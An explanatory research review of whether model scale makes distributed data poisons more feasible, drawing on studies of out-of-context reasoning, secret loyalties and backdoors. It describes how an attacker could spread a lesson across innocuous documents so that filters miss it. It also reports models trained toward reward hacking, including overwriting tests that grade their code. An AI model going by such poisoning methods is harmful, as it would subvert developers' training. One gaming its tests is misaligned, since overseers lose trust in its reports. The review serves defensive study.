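# Model scale and the feasibility of data poisons that work by inference across documents

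## What a distributed poison is, and what it would mean for scale to favour it

Data poisoning means placing chosen material in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a direct poison, each planted document shows or states the whole lesson the attacker wants learned, and the model picks it up by repetition. In a distributed poison, or dot-connecting poison, no single document contains the lesson. The attacker spreads evidence for it over many texts, each harmless when read alone, and relies on the model to draw the conclusion.

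Such an attack depends on the victim model's ability to infer, and larger language models generally infer better than smaller ones. Greater scale may still not make distributed poisons more feasible, because drawing a conclusion from scattered training documents is an unusual skill that may not improve as fast as other inference skills, and because a model able to draw the planted conclusion may also be able to recognise that it was planted.

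### How documents become behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers in current models, determine those probabilities. During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. Training on a passage leaves small changes in the parameters rather than a stored copy. The changes from different documents accumulate in the same parameters, which is why a lesson spread over many documents could have an effect.

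The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines pretraining as the part of training in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, and fine-tuning as the later process of adapting it to particular tasks. Pretraining requires more text than anyone could read. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers therefore scrape much of the text from public sources, where strangers can write. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller and more carefully chosen, though outside contractors often supply them. NIST acknowledges that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult.

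Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the subclass of poisoning in which the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions, such as a trigger phrase in the prompt, so ordinary testing can miss it. Whether a poison is distributed depends on how the attacker laid out the lesson in the data, not on when the behaviour appears, so a distributed poison could install either a backdoor or a general leaning with no trigger.

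The most serious version of this worry appears in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about attackers who might use poisoning to give an advanced system a secret loyalty and then use it to seize power. A position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. An attacker with that aim has an obvious reason to avoid documents that state the loyalty explicitly.

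### The train example

Suppose a trip report describes how Tilda, a fictional travel assistant, booked the morning train to Lyon. In another document, an expenses clerk complains that Tilda took the train to Hamburg when a flight cost less. A third is a thank-you note from a traveller who arrived late because Tilda chose a train over a faster coach. A few dozen more documents are similar. None of them would make a reader suspicious, and none mentions a preference, but together they imply that Tilda always prefers trains.

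Each of these documents is a fragment. The latent is the hidden fact, value or disposition that the reader has to infer from them together. A direct poison with the same lesson would consist of documents stating that Tilda always takes the train.

The evidence for the lesson lies in the documents taken together. Suppose an assistant with no preference would take the train on half of such trips. An assistant that always chooses the train is then only twice as likely to produce a single train booking, so one booking is next to no evidence of a preference. If the trips are independent, it is 1,024 times as likely to produce ten train bookings in a row. Even then, the documents may fit explanations other than the intended latent. If the train had been the cheapest option every time, the same ten documents would support "Tilda takes whatever is cheapest" equally well. Only fragments in which rail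 cost more, such as the Hamburg trip, distinguish the two explanations. A model could therefore learn a real pattern from the fragments and still miss the intended lesson.

One borderline case comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). A hypothetical company wants an even-handed tool for editing news but, through careless selection, fine-tunes it on articles that mostly take one political side. No attacker is involved. The case resembles a distributed poison in that the fault lies in the collection more than in any one article. The Tilda example requires inference, but here each one-sided article shows the slant openly, so the model can learn it without inference.

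A model may also learn a fact about Tilda from the fragments and still recommend flights. The poison works only if the model acts on the latent, for example because an operator deploys it under Tilda's name, or because the fragments were examples of the model's own choices. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, lists a case similar to the second, in which researchers train a model to pick risky options in financial decisions, without the word "risk" appearing in the data, and the model then describes itself as "risk-loving".

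### Inference without the evidence in view

A model's context is the text it is processing when it answers, meaning the prompt and whatever it has written so far. If a user pasted all the Tilda documents into a prompt and asked how Tilda likes to travel, most current models would answer correctly, and anyone reading the prompt could see why. A poisoner cannot count on the documents being in the prompt, so the model has to answer from what it learned from them during training.

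Out-of-context reasoning is a model's use of information from training that is absent from the prompt to reach a conclusion no training document states. Published definitions differ slightly. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) counts any case where a training document influences the model's output and the link between document and prompt is non-obvious enough to require real understanding of both. This includes cases with a single document. Evans requires a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, none of which appears in the context.

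The train example belongs to the inductive kind, in which a model infers a latent from many separate training examples. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *Connecting the Dots*. One procedure generates training documents that depend on a latent *z*, and another generates test questions that also depend on *z* but differ in form from the documents, so that a model can do well on the questions only by having learned *z*. Here *z* is Tilda's preference and the documents are trip records. A test question might be "Does Tilda enjoy flying?", or a request to plan Tilda's journey to Vienna. They studied this because a developer who censors a dangerous fact by deleting every statement of it from the training data may accidentally leave hints from which a model can rebuild it. A poisoner would plant such hints deliberately.

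Two-hop composition is a different sort of inference, and needs only two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use invented people: Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city with the unlikely name of Showing. In which city was Russ's spouse born? The question never mentions Hay, who is the bridge entity, the unnamed middle term that links the two facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write the structure as a function inside a function. If *r*₁ is "spouse of" and *r*₂ is "birthplace of", then

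*r*₁(Russ) = Hay, *r*₂(Hay) = Showing, and the answer is *r*₂(*r*₁(Russ)).

A distributed poison could also take this form. One document might mention that Tilda follows the Larch office's travel rules, and another that those rules require every traveller to go by train. Neither document mentions both Tilda and trains, so the Larch office is the bridge entity that links them.

The two kinds of inference probably happen at different times. Evans suggests that in the inductive case, some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict many similar documents. In composition, the model can store the two facts separately in its parameters until a question requires both, and it then has to combine them in a single forward pass, one run of the text through the network's layers. Increasing model size could therefore help with one kind of inference much more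 than the other.

This inference is easier if the model can use a chain of thought, which is reasoning it writes out before it answers. Once it has written "Russ is married to Hay", the bridge entity is in the context and the model only has to look up the second fact. Strict tests of out-of-context reasoning forbid chain of thought, but many deployed systems use it routinely, so a poison that fails the strict test might still work on them. The drawback for the attacker is that an overseer can read the written steps.

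A correct answer alone does not prove inference. An obscure page in the training data may have stated the conclusion outright, and Evans admits that researchers are often not sure whether a model inferred an answer or remembered it. Invented people and assistants are useful partly for this reason.

### Scale, capability and three measures of feasibility

Scale means a model's size in parameters, together with the data and computation used to train it. Capability means what the model can do. The two usually rise together. Bowen and colleagues recount that earlier work on scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from size, data and computation) found that prediction error falls in a regular way as those inputs grow, and that larger models learn more from each example. But capability also depends on the quality of the data, the design of the network and the fine-tuning. Letting a model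 write a chain of thought can also raise its capability without changing its parameters.

Many studies compare models that differ in both size and capability. Treutlein and colleagues caution that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models they compared, may also differ in architecture and fine-tuning method. Such a comparison can support the claim that better models are easier to poison this way, but to support the same claim about bigger models, one wants several sizes from one family, built and trained the same way.

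"More feasible" can mean that the attacker needs a smaller dose (fewer poisoned documents for a stated rate of success), that the same documents succeed more often, or that anyone is less likely to notice the attack.

The function *p*(*k*, *N*) gives the probability that a model of size *N* acts on the latent after training on data that contains *k* fragments. The dose for 80% success is the smallest *k* at which *p* reaches 0.8. Dose and success rate depend on the same function, so they will often change together, but they don't have to. If the success rate on one model levels off at 60% however many fragments the attacker adds, that model has no dose for 80% success. A larger model that levels off at 70% has no such dose either, but it is still easier to poison.

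Dose can be measured as a count of documents or as a share of the training data, and the choice matters when comparing models of different sizes. Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model ten times as large is trained on ten times as much text, so a fixed number of fragments makes up a tenth of its former share. If success depended on share, the same number of fragments would be less effective against a larger model. For the direct poisons that Souly and colleagues tested, however, success depended on the count, and 250 documents were enough at every size. The count also determines how much an attacker has to write and place.

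A person or filter may notice a poison when inspecting the data before training, the trained model may recognise the documents as planted and report them, or auditors may discover the poison afterwards by probing the model's behaviour. A filter that judges one document at a time has almost no evidence of a distributed poison, so catching one before training depends on examining many documents together.

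Scale can help the attacker on one measure and hurt on another. Let *q* be the chance of being noticed, assumed for simplicity to be independent of *p*. The attacker then succeeds unnoticed with probability *p*(1 − *q*). If, to use made-up numbers, a larger model raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.8 and *q* from 0.1 to 0.6, this probability falls from 0.36 to 0.32, even though the model is twice as easy to teach. Independence is doubtful in practice, because a model that has inferred Tilda's preference well enough to act on it can perhaps also state it when asked, though an auditor would have to think to ask about trains.

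### The positions to be tested

On one view, stronger inference helps the attacker. If larger models learn more from each example and connect more of what they have read, the same fragments should succeed more often, and fewer should be enough. Berglund and colleagues measured out-of-context reasoning because they wanted to forecast when models will become able to tell that they are being tested, and they treated it as a building block of that ability. They reported that out-of-context reasoning improved with size in both model families they tested. This view makes a falsifiable prediction that, within a single family and with the fragments held fixed, success should rise with parameter count.

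The opposing view is that some limits on composition survive scaling, so a larger model might store every fragment more faithfully and still fail to join them. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in two-hop questions, where recall of the bridge entity clearly improved with model size but use of it did not. They wondered whether today's architecture or pretraining imposes a fundamental limit. Balesni and colleagues say only that how this ability scales remains unclear. Even a firm limit would hinder some poisons more than others, since a lesson like the Tilda one, built up from dozens of similar examples, may not require the model to chain two stored facts.

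The remaining position is that stronger models may also become better at recognising manipulation, which would undo what the attacker gains from their inference. The nearest support comes from *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), which studies poisons that scatter plausible-looking reasoning steps over many training examples. It reports that models that reason at length often detect the resulting inconsistencies partway through and return to a sound line of argument before they answer. Catching a contradiction in its own reasoning while answering is some way from noticing a planted document, however, and a well-made set of Tilda fragments contains no contradiction for the model to catch. For this position to hold against distributed poisons, a model would have to find something suspicious in a pattern of individually innocent texts, and then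 report it to someone.

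## Models that act on documents describing a chatbot

Most of the experiments below give the model the conclusion that a distributed poison would leave it to infer, then test whether it behaves accordingly. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on plain statements about fictional chatbots, such as that one called Pangolin answers in German, and then tested whether the models would write German when prompted as Pangolin. These documents resemble a direct poison, except that they describe the behaviour without showing it. A model that had inferred Tilda's preference from trip reports would also have to turn a description into behaviour.

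### The fictional chatbots

Each of the seven chatbots had its own task. Albatross answers questions incorrectly, Aardvark replies to a country's name with its dialling code, and Quokka always replies with the same sentence, saying it is helpful, harmless and honest. The others give antonyms, pick out names and classify sentiment. No training document showed any of the chatbots performing its task. The test prompt gave a chatbot's name and a user's input, and the model had to respond as that chatbot would. Berglund and colleagues tried 100 inputs per chatbot, marked each output right or wrong, and averaged the accuracy over the seven tasks.

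Their first attempt, fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, failed. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% without fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways (such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and accuracy rose to 17%. They leave open why variety matters so much. One plausible reason is that a model can predict identical sentences by memorising their wording, but storing the underlying fact helps it predict varied ones. If so, a distributed poison has an advantage because its fragments are all different.

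Worked examples also helped, but only when combined with paraphrases. The training set described three further chatbots and, only for these, included 50 examples of each doing its task, so a model could learn that descriptions of chatbots generally predict what they do. With both paraphrases and examples, the largest GPT-3 reached 37%.

Berglund and colleagues also diluted the training set with ordinary web text, and accuracy fell only modestly even when that text made up 80% of the mixture. Real pretraining would dilute a poison far more.

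### Scores by model size

GPT-3 came in four sizes, of roughly 0.4, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. With paraphrases, examples and the standard prompt, they scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, respectively. Scores rose with model size for five of the seven prompt wordings that Berglund and colleagues tried. With the other two, which opened with a worked example, no model scored above 8%.

The paper reports that scores also rise with model size in LLaMA-1, but the evidence is thin. The published task scores average about 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 13-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model was clearly better at antonyms (51% against 31%).

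The GPT-3 averages also combine very uneven scores across tasks. Most of the smallest model's 10% came from Quokka's fixed sentence, which it produced about 60% of the time. The largest model always produced that sentence and got about 70% of the antonyms and 60% of the dialling codes, but it scored zero on the tasks of answering in German and answering wrongly. A model that has not learned Zimbabwe's dialling code will fail as Aardvark however well it has learned the description. To measure ability at the tasks separately, Berglund and colleagues also ran them with the description in the prompt. Larger models did better there too, and between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters those scores rose faster than the out-of-context ones. Some of the rise from 10% to 37% therefore reflects greater skill at the tasks themselves.

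In a harder version, the prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant" instead of naming the chatbot, so the model had to combine documents saying that a company called Latent makes Pangolin with others saying that Pangolin answers in German. The Larch office poison has the same form. On this version, the best model, the larger LLaMA, scored 9%. Most results were close to zero, but under one prompt wording, GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs. So the two-step inference is possible, but one task under one wording is weak evidence of a trend. Later experiments with invented facts test composition much more thoroughly.

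### Knowing a disposition and acting on it

When Berglund and colleagues tested only whether models could recall the descriptions, even the smallest GPT-3 eventually did as well as the largest. The small models did worse than the larger ones when they had to act on the descriptions. In this experiment, larger size mostly improved how well models used knowledge they all had. Larger models also needed fewer examples, both to recall the descriptions and to act on them.

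Knowledge that hardly shows in a model's behaviour can still affect later training. Berglund and colleagues trained the smaller LLaMA on the chatbot descriptions and then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training strengthens those that earn a high score. The prompts asked, in English, how Pangolin would review a film. A cheerful review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned 10 more. A control model, trained on the same data minus the Pangolin documents, never earned the bonus and levelled off at 0.94 points. After 500 steps, the model trained on those documents wrote in German 88% of the time and averaged about 9 points. In the earlier test, a LLaMA of the same size had answered in German as Pangolin only 9% of the time. An auditor who tested such a model before the reinforcement learning could easily have concluded that the documents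 had little effect.

A further experiment tested whether models favor the more reliable of two sources. Two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also contained unattributed statements that agreed with one outlet or the other. The largest GPT-3 model was then asked what the remaining 20 chatbots do. It gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40 chatbots, 100% when it had been right about 90% of them, 92% at 75%, and 60% at 50%. Poisoned documents may therefore have less influence if the rest of the corpus contradicts their source. However, this experiment tested only recall. Berglund and colleagues also tried to combine source reliability with acting on the description, but their early results were inconclusive.

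### Stated facts against examples

The chatbot data contained nothing that contradicted the descriptions of the seven test chatbots. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested statements that conflicted with the behavior shown in example conversations. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant refuses to give medical advice, and added statements that chatbots should answer questions about particular body parts, such as the ear, that the conversations never mentioned. They measured how far the statements moved the model towards giving advice about those parts.

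They measured this in log-odds. If *p* is the probability of the answer that the statements favour, the effect is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] with the statements − ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] with the examples alone.

Shifts are measured in nats, and a shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the medical test the average shift was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. Meinke and Evans compare this to the chance of advice rising from 1% to 3%, but their own formula gives a rise to about 1.8%. They call the effect very weak.

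They used a simpler task to study the effect of model size: writing short profiles of schoolteachers. In the examples, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse. The added statements said that nearly all teachers in a country absent from the examples, such as Italy, were of the sex less common in that region's examples. The table shows the resulting shifts alongside the chatbot scores for the same four sizes of GPT-3.

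| GPT-3 parameters | Chatbot test: accuracy | Teacher test: shift in nats | Teacher test, statements naming only cities: shift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 10% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 14% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 29% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 175 billion | 37% | 0.52 | 0.22 |

A model that followed the examples perfectly would give the stated sex a probability of 20%, and one that followed the statements would give it about 90%, a difference of 3.6 nats. The largest GPT-3 shifted by 0.52 nats, enough to go from 20% to 30%. The Llama-2 models shifted more, but the smaller one shifted further than the larger (1.46 nats at 7 billion parameters, 0.99 at 13 billion). When Meinke and Evans also added true statements about countries that the examples did cover, the shifts grew at every size of GPT-3, and the slight trend with size nearly vanished (0.61 nats at the smallest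 size, 0.64 at the largest).

The last column is the most relevant to distributed poisons. The statements used there never named the country, but each mentioned one of its four or five largest cities. The test asked about the country, so the model had to generalise across documents. The statements produced a small effect, which was no larger at 175 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion.

Meinke and Evans also report a null result from training the largest GPT-3 on weather reports that alternated between sunny and rainy years. The model learned the alternation and extended it to new years, but statements about particular years changed its predictions by −0.01 ± 0.22 nats. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on stated facts but did not find strong evidence of this. They speculate that poisoners might one day plant statements instead of examples.

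### Why one effect climbs while the other stays nearly flat

Both results can be true, partly because accuracy and log-odds are different measures. A shift of one nat in log-odds raises a 2% chance to 5%, but a 40% chance to 64%. If larger models start closer to the right answer for any reason, the same shift from the documents will produce a bigger gain in accuracy.

The tasks also differ. To score as Aardvark, a model must follow the description and also know the dialling code. Suppose models of every size follow descriptions 40% of the time, but a small one can do the task on 25% of inputs and a large one on 90%. Their scores would be 10% and 36%, very close to the real figures for the smallest and largest GPT-3, even though both follow descriptions equally often. The 40%, 25% and 90% are invented, and how much of the real gap comes from task ability is unknown. Task ability can have little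 effect on the teacher test, because the model only has to choose between "Male" and "Female".

The opposing examples are probably the main reason for the contrast. A larger model may be better at learning both the statements about Italy and the European pattern, and the two gains would partly cancel. Paraphrasing explains much less of the contrast. The chatbot experiments succeeded only with paraphrasing, but Meinke and Evans also used about 200 phrasings of each claim.

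The better test for judging a poison depends on what the poison has to overcome. If Tilda is a new name and the model has read nothing else about it, the chatbot test is the closer match, and scale helps. An attacker who wants an established assistant to start preferring trains has to outweigh many examples of that assistant booking whatever suits the traveller. The teacher test is closer to that case, and scale helped very little in that test.

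### From behaviour back to the chatbot

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the opposite inference, from a chatbot's replies to its name. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Then they put sample replies in the prompt, as though the model had written them, and asked it for its name.

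GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when it had seen no replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. The German replies therefore added about 1.7 nats of evidence, more than any shift in the teacher test. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to name Axolotl. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability with any of the three.

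In their other experiment, Imran and colleagues trained both models for seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4o reached a 50% share of such words after four rounds if it had first been trained on the descriptions, and after seven if it had not. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o result fits the film-review experiment, where earlier documents also made later training take effect faster. It is less clear that GPT-4o learned faster because it inferred that it was Axolotl, since it gave that name less and less often after the second round.

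Imran and colleagues conjecture that the difference between the two models comes from parameter count. They may be right, but they compared only two models, and the larger one recognised only one chatbot in three from sample replies. This ability would matter to a poisoner, since a model that can recognise a described character from its conduct doesn't need the character's name in the prompt.

### Sports teams and politics

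None of these experiments hid the lesson, but Terry (2026) came closer in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. He fine-tuned two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned from 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other from 98 answers naming teams from coastal states. An answer like "Clemson football" seems harmless on its own, but the answers in each set share a region, and Americans associate those regions with different politics. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

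Instead, both models moved away from the original in much the same way on nine questions that he had registered in advance, each asking for a rating from 0 to 9. Both gave more favourable ratings to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. Both sometimes rated support for gay marriage at 1, where the original had given 9 with near certainty.

Terry suggests that the models may have learned to voice opinions, which the original model usually declined to do, or that fine-tuning may have damaged them. When he asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, some answers contradicted the rating and others made no sense. The coastal model justified one rating with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Either explanation fits the two models' resemblance to each other better than an inference from region to politics does.

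This is weak evidence against distributed poisons. Terry used one model size and about a hundred very short examples per copy. All nine questions were political, so the study cannot show whether the models failed to identify the shared region or identified it but drew no political conclusion. It does show that an observer can easily mistake drift for inference. If Terry had trained only the Southern model and asked only about gun rights, the prediction would have seemed to come true.

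A belief may be easier to plant when the training text expresses it more directly. A person's reaction to an insult is good evidence of their self-regard, whereas their favourite team is only weak evidence of how they vote. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that the planted beliefs persisted under an ordinary assistant prompt, though the shift was only 44% to 88% as large as in the training setting. Models trained towards believing they were worthless became less likely to state a need, by 12 to 15 percentage points in four of the sets tested. Beliefs about being unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour.

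### From single sentences to synthetic documents

GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 are old models, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Researchers have since replaced the one-line descriptions with synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, papers and reports that treat a claim as true. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts the claims that researchers have planted into facts about the world, facts about the model's own training, and descriptions of how AI systems behave. It adds a fourth category, descriptions of the people who use AI, and finds that these descriptions alone change how much a model trusts and cooperates.

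Training a model on documents that describe a behaviour does not guarantee that the model will adopt it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text of which about 1% depicted AI systems behaving either well or badly. The results for bad behaviour are discouraging for a poisoner, since thousands of documents per scenario raised the rate of harmful choices only from 45% to 51% on the scenarios they covered and left it at 40% on others. Documents about good behaviour cut these rates to 9% and 6% respectively. Tice and colleagues did find other ways of adding the harmful documents that had lasting effects, but they trained only one size of model.

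Models that learn to reward hack, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, can begin to misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether giving Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct would prevent this wider misbehaviour. It did not.

The best later evidence on size comes from Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a series of the company's pretrained models, identified only by labels such as S, L and XL, on documents claiming that its assistant Claude often hacks rewards. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could score the reasoning and the behaviour separately.

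The documents changed the reasoning of larger models more. In the XL model, the share of responses whose reasoning aimed at reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%, and smaller models showed smaller increases. Within this one series of models, size had a less steady effect on behaviour. Reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% in the XL model but did not rise in the L model, and Hu and colleagues say they don't know why. They describe the work as preliminary, and they used a very large amount of text, about 150 million tokens. In a separate Anthropic model, Haiku, realistic post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) removed most of the effect. The worst behaviour, overwriting the tests that grade the model's code, fell to zero or to within error of zero.

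## Inferring hidden values from scattered examples: GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of small observations that all depended on a hidden value, then asked the models about that value. Across five tasks, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They had to infer the conclusion because no training document contained it, whereas a model trained on descriptions of Pangolin has already read the conclusion it is tested on. A poison like the Tilda one requires the same kind of inference, so these results bear on it more directly than the chatbot results do.

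### Finding a city from distances

In the Locations task, each document gives the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a code name. One gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, so City 50337 lies somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city leaves at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third distance usually determines which is correct. Someone with a globe could therefore find the place from a few documents, but not from any single one. Treutlein and colleagues added up to 200 km of random error to each distance and rounded the result. They also left out all known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden place, because a document that put City 50337 near Versailles would give the answer away.

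The hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers compared each with 500 known cities, by both distance and direction, in five phrasings. Comparisons among the hidden places brought the total to 5,045 examples per place. After one pass through this data, GPT-3.5 estimated distances to new, faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. It named the correct city 56% of the time when asked what the code name stood for. It also put 57% probability on the correct local dish when given four alternatives from neighbouring countries. No training document mentioned food, so the model must have connected the code name with what it already knew about France or Japan.

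Some correct answers could be luck, because models tend to answer "Paris" when asked to name a city. For free answers, the researchers therefore also measured how often the model gave the correct name when they asked about a random code instead. A model that called all five places Paris would score 20% on both the real questions and this baseline, so it would get no credit for inference. The untrained model would be a poor baseline here because it mostly refuses to say what City 50337 is, so beating it would show little. The researchers did use it for multiple-choice questions, where refusal is not a problem. GPT-3.5 consistently beat its baselines.

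The set-up made inference easier than it would be in a poisoning attack. In training and in testing, the prompt said that the model worked for a company that encodes the world's cities, which indicated what sort of thing to infer. The hidden cities were also all famous. When the researchers tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The 56% therefore applies to latents the model was already likely to name. If the same is true of dispositions, fragments meant to teach an unusual preference might teach a similar but more familiar one, for example that Tilda likes to save money.

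### Coins, functions and parity

The Coins task tests whether a model can combine many pieces of evidence that are each almost uninformative on their own. Each document reports one flip of a coin with a neutral name such as KLS. In every run, two coins were fair, one was biased towards heads and one was equally biased towards tails. The favoured side had a probability of 0.7 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half. For the heads-biased coin, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 over 0.7 by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that even an ideal observer needs 122 flips to tell the two biases apart with 90% reliability, and 200 flips for 95%. The models saw 1,500 flips of each coin.

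The researchers could tell from the models' probabilities which bias 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had trained on. The models' own answers were much less accurate. All of them were most likely to answer 0.8, and those trained on 0.8 were just more likely to do so. The models also overshot on the training task, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads in 80% of the documents. The researchers do not know why, but suspect a side effect of how OpenAI trains its chat models, or something in its fine-tuning service.

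In the Functions task, each document applies a function with a meaningless name to a number and gives the result. One document shows that kwoats(−75) is −19. That fits division by 4, rounded down, but also adding 56, so the model needs several examples to identify the function. After training on 19 such functions, GPT-3.5 could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple ones. It could also give an input that would produce a stated output. In a separate run, it handled functions such as *x* + 883, which are unlikely to have appeared often in its earlier training data.

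GPT-3.5's results varied widely between functions, though. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having inferred *x* + 5, which it often defined as *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3. It also struggled with functions that both multiply and add. Combining two inferred functions was harder still. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, and by 20 when it had to add or subtract their outputs. Even for these results, the researchers had to include worked combinations of eight other functions in the training data, because the task was otherwise too hard. A poison that required a model to infer two latents and then combine them would probably fail on GPT-3.5.

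The Parity task has eight hidden variables, each 0 or 1. Each document states whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even. Eight independent sums are enough in principle to determine all eight values, but the problem is a standard hard case in learning theory, partly because getting most of the variables right helps so little with the predictions. After 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the right value when asked for a variable directly, compared with 50% for guessing.

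The Parity task mostly tests whether a model can connect documents, but some documents reveal a variable's value on their own. The researchers drew the variables for each sum with replacement, so some of them cancel. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. If the three lengths of sum were equally common, about 6% of the documents revealed a single variable's value in this way to a model that could do the cancelling.

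### Latents without a name

In these four tasks, a code name marks every document that bears on a given latent, so the model can attach what it learns to the name. The Tilda fragments have the same advantage. Treutlein and colleagues removed it in the Mixture of Functions task. For each run, they chose two of five functions, and each document applied one of them to three numbers, with no name and no hint that there were two functions.

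GPT-3.5 learned to reproduce this pattern almost perfectly. It did poorly, though better than its baseline, when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five. It did even that well only when the researchers began each question with a training-style example whose outputs they had blanked out. So a model can fit the documents without being able to identify what they have in common. An attacker who only wants more of the behaviour that the fragments show may not need the model to identify it, but one who wants the latent to carry over to new situations probably does.

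Some later results with unnamed latents are more striking. Terry summarises experiments in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code described its own code as insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act generally as though it came from that century. The second case is close to a distributed poison, because nobody would find a document with one old-fashioned bird name suspicious.

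All five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* concentrated the training on the hidden value. The fine-tuning data contained only the task, and the researchers trained the models only on the answers, such as a distance or the result of a coin flip, which directly reflect that value. By contrast, most words in a trip report have nothing to do with whether Tilda prefers trains, so only a small part of the training on it would push the model towards that conclusion. Treutlein and colleagues expected realistic data to be harder to learn from because so much of it is irrelevant, although they thought its diversity might help. They did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work, so the 5,045 they used per city does not show how many a poison would need.

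### What changed with GPT-4

Treutlein and colleagues repeated four of the tasks on GPT-4 with the same training data and settings. They left out Functions because of the cost.

| Task | Models fine-tuned: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Did GPT-4 fit the training task better? | Did GPT-4 answer better about the latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 10, 5 | Yes, error fell from about 280 km to 180 km | Yes |
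| Coins | 24, 8 | No | Yes, except on the exact bias |
| Mixture of Functions | 20, 10 | No | Yes |
| Parity | 10, 5 | No | Yes |
| Functions | 10, 0 | Not run | Not run |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on average in all four tasks. In Locations, this may be because it learned the training task more thoroughly, since it also predicted held-out training examples better. In the other three tasks, GPT-4 predicted those examples no better than GPT-3.5 did but still gave better answers about what they implied. This is the most worrying result in the paper for anyone concerned about distributed poisons. It suggests that a stronger model could infer more from the same fragments, and that a developer who checked only how well the model fitted its data would see no difference.

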